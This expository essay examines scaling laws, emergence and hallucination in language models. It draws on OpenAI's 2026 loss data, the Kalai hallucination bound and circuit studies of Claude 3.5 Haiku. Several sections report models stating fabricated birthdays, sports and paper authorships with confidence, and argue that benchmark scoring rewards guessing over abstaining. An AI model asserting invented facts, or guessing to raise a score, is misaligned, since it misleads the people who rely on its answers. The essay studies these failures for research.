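In November 2026 OpenAI released data that can be used to test how far such laws can be trusted. Pachocki (2026) published the loss of the company's base models, which have been pretrained on large amounts of text but not trained further, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed these data for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR estimates that the ratio is between four and ten, depending on the method used to fit the trend.

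A standard scaling law suggests the opposite. If computation grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by a constant factor each year. For example, it might go from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1, so the yearly improvement falls from 0.2 to 0.1. With the same exponent and the same distance from the floor, a company that had been increasing computation fourfold a year would have to increase it nearly 19,000-fold a year (4^7.1) to get a 7.1-fold speed-up from computation alone.

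That doesn't refute the law, since dates aren't part of it. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. Without it, one can't tell whether OpenAI moved quickly along the old curve or onto a new one. The forum writer gw argues for a bit of both in *gw's Shortform* (2026), citing the view that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and a statement by its president, Greg Brockman, that a model from about March 2026 brought two years of research to fruition at once. The slow period would then need explaining as much as the fast one.

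Some arithmetic makes this plausible. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, adopting two years of unused progress all at once would act like a sudden eightfold increase in computation. Whether that is enough depends on the loss floor, which Pachocki lists among the unknowns. Suppose loss drops from 0.60 to 0.50, and the part above the floor is proportional to computation to the power −0.15, roughly what Hoffmann's fit implies. With a floor of 0, the drop takes 3.4 times the computation, which the eightfold increase would cover, but with a floor of 0.40 it takes about 100 times, which would require a far larger advance.

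### What has to stay fixed

Boyle's law, that halving a gas's volume doubles its pressure, holds only at a constant temperature. A scaling law also holds only under certain conditions, and the first is that loss is measured the same way throughout. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 300. If one tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) divides the passage into 200 tokens, the loss per token is 1.5. If another divides it into 150, the loss per token is 2, though the model predicts the passage equally well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer after GPT-4, and the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artifact. The post expresses doubt about Ord's suspicion, and the change of tokenizer would not explain a break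 in the curve two years later.

The training data also have to stay the same, or at least the same in kind. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They compared the models by their scores on ten easy tests rather than by loss, because a model does better on text that resembles its own training data. In the formula, improvements like these would change A and B but not the exponents.

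But exponents can change as well. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses training methods that help more in larger runs. In a made-up example, one method has the same effect as multiplying computation by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Effective computation then grows as the 1.11th power of real computation, which would raise an exponent of 0.15 to about 0.17. Someone who fitted the law to small runs with the old method would predict too little progress.

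A scaling law can explain why one model has a lower loss than another if both come from the same training recipe and differ in size or data. Explaining differences across several generations of models requires explaining changes in the recipe, which the law does not do.

### The same loss, different abilities

Even a scaling law that predicted loss perfectly would explain a model's abilities only if loss determined them. Du and colleagues found that it nearly does under controlled conditions. When models of different sizes were trained with the same data, tokenizer and architecture, they performed about equally well once they reached the same loss.

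Outside those conditions the link is much looser. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI model. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage at all. (Jared Kaplan also led the 2020 study that made scaling laws for language models well known.)

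Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured this for 19 reasoning models with public weights. Among models with equal loss, an index that combines many tests rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best public-weight reasoning models overall. So about half of the progress came without any improvement in loss. The result was nearly the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's choice of code distorts its chart.

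In Woodward's terms, pretraining loss does not make the remaining details irrelevant to ability, because changing the later training changes the ability while the pretraining loss stays fixed. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

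The 2026 data contain the reverse of Wei's puzzle. Loss began to fall much faster, but Techkoll reports no matching break in two indexes of ability. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, such as written-out reasoning, and that progress in this can raise test scores when loss barely changes. Ability may therefore have improved quickly for one reason before 2026 and for another afterwards. The sudden changes one finds still depend on the score one uses. On several measures, Epoch AI, a research group, found a one-time jump in ability around the arrival of reasoning models, followed by faster progress, but a coding test that allowed five attempts and no outside tools showed no acceleration.

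### Molecules and skills

Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Boyle's law as well as Kepler's, and the discrete-skill model extends the comparison to molecules. Gas pressure is steady although it comes from separate collisions, and loss would likewise fall steadily although it depends on separate skills. Both averages are predictable because no single event contributes much to them. For the same reason, they contain almost no information about any single event, such as when a particular molecule will hit the wall or when a network will learn a particular skill.

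Knowing that some skill will arrive on schedule is little help without knowing which one, because skills are not interchangeable the way molecules are. People want to know, for example, when models will be able to find security flaws in software. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked about OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

The evidence linking molecules to the gas law is also much stronger than the evidence linking skills to scaling laws. Physicists can count and weigh molecules independently of the gas law, and their theory gives the law's constant as well as its form. Researchers so far infer skills mostly from the loss curves that the skills are supposed to explain, and the exponent α enters the model as an assumption about frequencies. The interference account explains its exponent better, because it derives it from geometry.

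Gases also show how a smooth law can miss a sudden change in the whole system. The ideal gas law predicts that steam cooled at ordinary pressure will shrink steadily, but at 100 degrees Celsius the steam condenses and takes up less than a thousandth of the space. Explaining this requires adding the attraction between molecules, which the ideal gas law leaves out. A network's abilities could change suddenly in a similar way if skills build on each other, so that a tenth skill is useless without the other nine. The simple sum over independent skills would then not apply.

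### What should count as emergence

Whether an ability is emergent by Wei's definition depends partly on the forecaster. Once someone finds a score that improves smoothly, the ability becomes predictable and stops being emergent, though the model hasn't changed. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell propose a different standard, taken from the study of complex systems. By this standard, a property is emergent if a few higher-level variables can replace a system's many detailed ones in describing and predicting its behavior. For example, engineers can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure, density and viscosity, without tracking individual molecules.

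By this standard, it doesn't matter how suddenly an ability appears. Imagine two models that learn to add any two whole numbers below 100. One stores all 10,000 answers, and the other represents the digits and a carry. The first might pass a strict test abruptly and the second might improve slowly, but only the second has replaced many facts with a few variables. Even grokking, which is very sudden, would count as emergence because the networks end up with a compact representation built from waves, not because of its speed. Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent abilities from emergent intelligence, which they associate with doing more with less. A model that acquires each new ability only through more data and more weights might have emergent abilities without emergent intelligence.

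The definition seems better than Wei's for explaining how a model does something. It is harder to apply, because a higher score is not enough evidence and researchers have to examine the model's internals. They then face the problem Sutter and colleagues raised, that a flexible enough mapping can find almost any higher-level variables in almost any network. The definition also does not tell us whether people would see a new ability coming, which was the question that made Wei's examples worrying.

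### Telling the accounts apart

Comparing short and long answers is a fairly clean way to test whether a sudden jump in a given ability comes from the scoring rule. If it does, the jump should come at a larger model size for longer answers, by an amount one can calculate. A five-token answer is right half the time when each token is right with probability 0.87, while a ten-token answer requires a probability of 0.93. Accuracy on single tokens should show no sharp rise. If the ability instead depends on one discrete skill, single-token accuracy should also jump, at about the same model size for short and long answers.

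Researchers would need models closely spaced in size and trained with the same recipe, several random seeds for each size, and enough questions to detect a success rate of one in a thousand. They could then extend the trend in token probabilities from the small models, convert it to a predicted score for the large model, and check the prediction against its actual score. They could also double the share of training text that requires a suspected skill. Under Michaud's model, the skill should then appear after half as much data and as abruptly as before, whereas a gradual ability should still improve gradually.

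If an ability appears after reinforcement learning, researchers would need a different comparison, because the base model stays the same. They would have to test copies saved at short intervals during that training and look for a sudden jump in ability between one copy and the next.

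## Can a theorem about learning explain one false answer?

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and with no sign of doubt, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

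Some researchers explain false answers with a theorem about what any model can learn from its training text. Researchers at Anthropic have explained similar answers by tracing the features active inside one model when it gave them.

### Generating and classifying

The theorem connects two tasks, producing statements and sorting them into true and false. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the source of the training text and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can take this test if we convert its probabilities into verdicts. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so we count a birthday as "true" if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. Kalai and colleagues prove that

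error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − v/w − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own answers that are false. Here v is the largest number of acceptable answers to any question, and w is the smallest number of wrong ones. For birthdays, v/w is 2/364, because the correct date and "I don't know" are both acceptable and the other 364 dates are wrong.

The last term, δ, concerns calibration, which means that a model's probabilities match actual frequencies. δ is the difference between the share of the model's answers that lie above the threshold and the share of the source's answers that do. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ isn't zero, multiplying the probabilities above the threshold by some factor and adjusting the rest to compensate would lower the loss.

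### Two hundred birthdays in a thousand

Suppose the training text states 1,000 birthdays, and 200 of these statements are about people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in it. If we take out one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't give that person's birthday. The next statement from the same source is in the same position as the one we took out, so about a fifth of new statements will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

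Now suppose three models have memorized every birthday in the text. We ask them about people as often as the source mentions them, so a fifth of the questions are about unseen birthdays. The models differ only in how they answer those:

| Answer for an unseen birthday | Error rate | δ | Lowest error rate the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 365 dates, with equal probability | 0.199 | 0 | 0.195 |
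| "I don't know" | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always 1 January | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |

When used as classifiers, all three reject nearly all the true statements about unseen birthdays. Those statements make up a fifth of the true half of the test, so the misclassification rate is about 0.1. Doubling it gives 0.2.

Pretraining favors the first model. The source gives a date after each of these names, so a model that assigns zero probability to the right date has an infinite loss. The first model's probabilities reflect its uncertainty, but each answer it writes contains a single date and so looks confident. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates look like such guesses.

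The 20% in the example is a share of statements, not of people. If the text mentioned 200 people once and another 800 ten times each, the 200 single mentions would be only 2.4% of its 8,200 statements. The full theorem also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of statements, to allow for chance. For N = 1,000 this term is 2.4, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a text that small. For 100 million statements it is 0.015, and the guaranteed error rate is about 18% minus δ.

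The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that people ask about things as often as the text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. But another assumption is that the facts are arbitrary, so knowing one doesn't help a model guess another. When this assumption fails, a model can make fewer errors.

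Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, studied an earlier version of the bound in a controlled setting. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), their simulations showed that novelty in the training set drives hallucination as the theory predicts. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier version defines a fact as anything the source of the documents could contain. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a true statement that is absent from Wikipedia. This hardly matters for birthdays, since a person has only one, but it matters for models that people use to find new truths.

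### Scores that reward guessing

Companies train their models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues have a separate argument about why false answers persist after this training. Most benchmarks, including nine of the ten popular ones they examined, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

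*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple remedy for false answers on four models and 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, false answers fell from about 28% to 9%, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, so the remedy looked harmful under the usual scoring. The researchers then added a note to each question offering half credit for abstaining, which makes guessing worthwhile only when an answer is more likely right than wrong. On an equivalent scale, where a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −1, the remedy raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55.

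This is good evidence that the usual scoring discourages one effective remedy, but weaker evidence that scoring is why models hallucinate, because the experiment didn't retrain any models under different scoring rules.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs, which trace the features behind a single response, to look inside Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cause of false answers. When they gave the model the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked for Batkin's sport in a chat message, it produced an apology and a claim that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

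In the graph for the apology, features that respond to almost any chat activated a group of "can't answer" features, so refusing seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activated the group further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball".

The researchers tested this by changing the features' activity:

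| Question | Usual answer | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | An apology | Activate known-answer features | A seemingly random sport, sometimes chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Suppress known-answer features | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Activate unfamiliar-name features | Still no refusal |
| A paper by Josh Batson | An apology | Activate known-answer features | A false answer |
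| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | A famous paper by other people | Strongly suppress known-answer features | Eventually a refusal |

The last row concerns a false answer that Haiku gave without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a landmark paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they suppressed the refusal. Haiku apologized when asked the same question about Batson, a less well-known researcher who worked on the study.

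The third row doesn't fit the explanation. The changes also had to be very large compared with the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### Natural values and late corrections

Large changes are a problem because they can force a behavior through pathways that the model doesn't normally use. Che and Li (2026) examined this in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, using Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Other researchers had found one feature in the model for familiar people, films, cities and songs, and another for unfamiliar ones. Amplifying the unfamiliar feature made the model decline nearly every question about unfamiliar names. Amplifying the familiar feature made the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist.

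Che and Li instead copied a feature's value from one question into a matching question. Suppose the model declines 80% of questions about unfamiliar films and 10% of questions about familiar ones. If copying the feature's values from the unfamiliar questions into the familiar ones raised the 10% to 45%, the feature would account for half the difference. The published features accounted for only a small fraction. A direction that controls whether the model refuses instructions did have an effect at natural values, so the method can detect such effects.

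The result involved different features in a different model, so it doesn't refute the account of Haiku. The evidence from Haiku also relies on unnaturally large changes, though. It shows that the known-answer features can prevent a refusal, but less clearly that they did so in the Karpathy case.

Refusal may not be the default in other models either. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models on questions that have no answer or lack the information needed for one. Just before each response, they compared the model's scores for the highest-scoring first word of an answer and the highest-scoring first word of an abstention. On average, the answer word scored at least as high on 27% of the questions. Components that favored answering acted in earlier layers, while those that favored abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the outcome.

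A model can even detect a problem and still respond wrongly. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activity that perfectly separated invented things from real ones. On questions like "What is the capital of Norlandia?", the same direction pushed the output toward a made-up answer.

### What each explanation leaves out

The bound based on facts seen once doesn't apply well to the Karpathy answer. Kalai and colleagues say that publications should rarely be one-off facts, since web pages, résumés and other papers all mention them, yet false references are a well-known kind of hallucination. They suggest the cause may be a poor model, one that represents publications less reliably than a database would. That is consistent with their general theorem but doesn't explain much about what went wrong. The circuit provides a more specific explanation, that recognizing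 a name can suppress a refusal even if the model can't recall the fact.

The circuit-level explanation, in turn, assumes that Haiku would guess if nothing stopped it. The pickleball example shows this tendency but doesn't explain it. Lindsey and colleagues attribute it to pretraining, which rewards plausible continuations. Even a complete account of the Karpathy answer wouldn't show how many models refuse by default, or why they keep making such errors.

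### Constraints

The philosopher Marc Lange argues that some explanations work by showing that an outcome had to happen whatever the causes were. A mother can't share 23 whole strawberries equally among three children because 23 isn't divisible by 3. Describing how she handed them out wouldn't help explain why she failed.

*Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, by Buijsman, applies this idea to machine learning. One example is a theorem that a predictor usually cannot satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once. Suppose 50% of women and 20% of men carry a disease, and a test correctly classifies 80% of carriers and 80% of non-carriers in both groups. It flags 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% of women but only 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of men. The test could keep both accuracy rates equal across the groups and also flag the same share of each only if it flagged carriers and non-carriers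 equally often, which would make it useless.

The theorem about false answers has the same form. For the birthdays, and leaving out the allowance for chance, it implies that

error rate + δ ≥ 0.195

All three models in the first table obey this constraint, but they divide the total differently, so the constraint doesn't make false answers unavoidable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that they aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain. The constraint explains why every calibrated model gives some false answers, but not which questions it will get wrong, just as arithmetic doesn't determine which child gets an extra strawberry.

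Buijsman also considers the problem that a deduction can run from effect to cause, as when someone deduces a flagpole's height from its shadow, and so fail to explain its conclusion. For ordinary predictions, the program takes the input before it produces the output, and that order sets the direction of explanation. The fairness theorem has no such order. The birthday bound does, because the text exists before the model. One could estimate from a calibrated model's error rate how many birthdays appeared only once in the text, but the errors don't explain why a newspaper printed somebody's birthday only once.

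### Can a rate explain a single case?

Philosophers have long disagreed about when statistics can explain a single event. Hempel required the explanation to make the event highly probable. An error rate of 20% doesn't make it highly probable that a particular answer is false. But if the model has never seen a person's birthday and gives a date anyway, the date has a 364/365 (99.7%) chance of being wrong. That meets Hempel's standard, but the explanation depends on both conditions, which the theorem doesn't establish.

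Wesley Salmon argued in the 1970s that an explanation doesn't have to make the outcome highly probable. Only a minority of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a form of brain damage, but nobody else does, so syphilis helps explain a case of paresis. For Salmon, a factor is relevant if it changes the probability of the outcome. A birthday's absence from the training text changes the probability of an error, since the model in the example makes no errors on birthdays it has seen. The overall rate of 20% is the same for every question, so it doesn't help explain a single error, though it can help explain why one model makes more errors than another that learned from a different text.

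Peter Railton proposed in 1978 that we explain a chance event by deriving its probability from the mechanism that produced it, and then adding that it happened. Physicists can explain a uranium atom's decay in a given minute this way, however unlikely it was. Language models seem to suit this account, because the network calculates a probability for each possible next word and the program then draws one. If "Pickleball" had a 6% probability (an invented figure), the network's calculation explains the 6%, and nothing else about the network explains why the program drew "Pickleball" rather than "Tennis".

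However, Railton meant this account for real chance, and a computer's "random" draws are normally determined by a starting number. A program can also be set to choose the most probable word every time. In either case, the full explanation is deterministic and includes the features that gave the word its probability. On Railton's account, the circuit therefore partly explains the single answer, while the theorem is at most background to an explanation.

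Salmon's view seems better for the question of why a guessed birthday was wrong, since the missing information made the difference and details of the circuit would add little. Railton's demand for a mechanism is reasonable for the question of why the model guessed at all, because two models with the same gaps in their training text can behave differently.

### Where the remedies differ

Kalai and colleagues would deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. The research on circuits suggests improving the signal that decides between answering and refusing. These remedies can conflict if that signal is poor.

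Suppose a model can tell only whether a name is familiar. Of 100 questions, 70 are about familiar people and facts it has learned, 20 are about familiar people and facts it hasn't learned, and 10 are about unfamiliar people. If an error loses one point, answering every question about a familiar person scores 70 − 20 = 50 points, so the model should answer them all, including the 20 it gets wrong. If an error loses nine points, the same strategy scores 70 − 180 = −110, so the model should refuse them all, including the 70 it would get right. Whatever the penalty, the model can't answer the 70 and refuse the 20 without a better signal than familiarity.

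Training under the new scoring might improve it, but research on refusal training gives some reason for doubt. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes false answers that draw on what a model has learned about the subject, as the Karpathy answer seems to, from those that don't. Researchers trained a Llama model to refuse 1,000 questions that led to the second kind of false answer. It then refused 82% of new questions of that type, but only 28% of questions that led to the first kind. Training on questions that led to the first kind raised refusals of new ones only to 33%.

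Nguyen and colleagues had more success with a small classifier that reads the components they identified. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own scores did, and it abstained on answerable questions 2.5 times less often. A remedy like this could reduce false answers without losing many correct ones, so companies might adopt it even if benchmarks kept their current scoring.

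One could compare the two remedies by training copies of the same base model under the old and new scoring. If false answers about familiar people fell while right answers about them stayed about the same, the new scoring would have improved the signal. If both fell, it would only have made the model more cautious.

### If a model beat the bound

Haiku's refusal to name Batkin's sport doesn't conflict with the theorem, because later training can move a model away from calibration, and a large δ lowers the bound. A calibrated model with too few errors would conflict with it. Suppose a base model with a δ of 0.02 learns from 100 million statements, a fifth of them about birthdays that appear once. The theorem then requires an error rate of at least 16%, so a measured rate of 5% would contradict it.

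The theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Most likely, one of the theorem's assumptions would be false. The text might repeat some birthdays in other languages, where the count missed them. The people in the test questions might be more famous than those in the text. Or birthdays might not be arbitrary, for example if people named Noel are often born in December.

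Researchers could look inside the model to find out whether it was using a pattern that the theorem assumes does not exist. If features for first names activated features for months, and suppressing those connections raised the error rate to about 16%, the model would have been using such a pattern.
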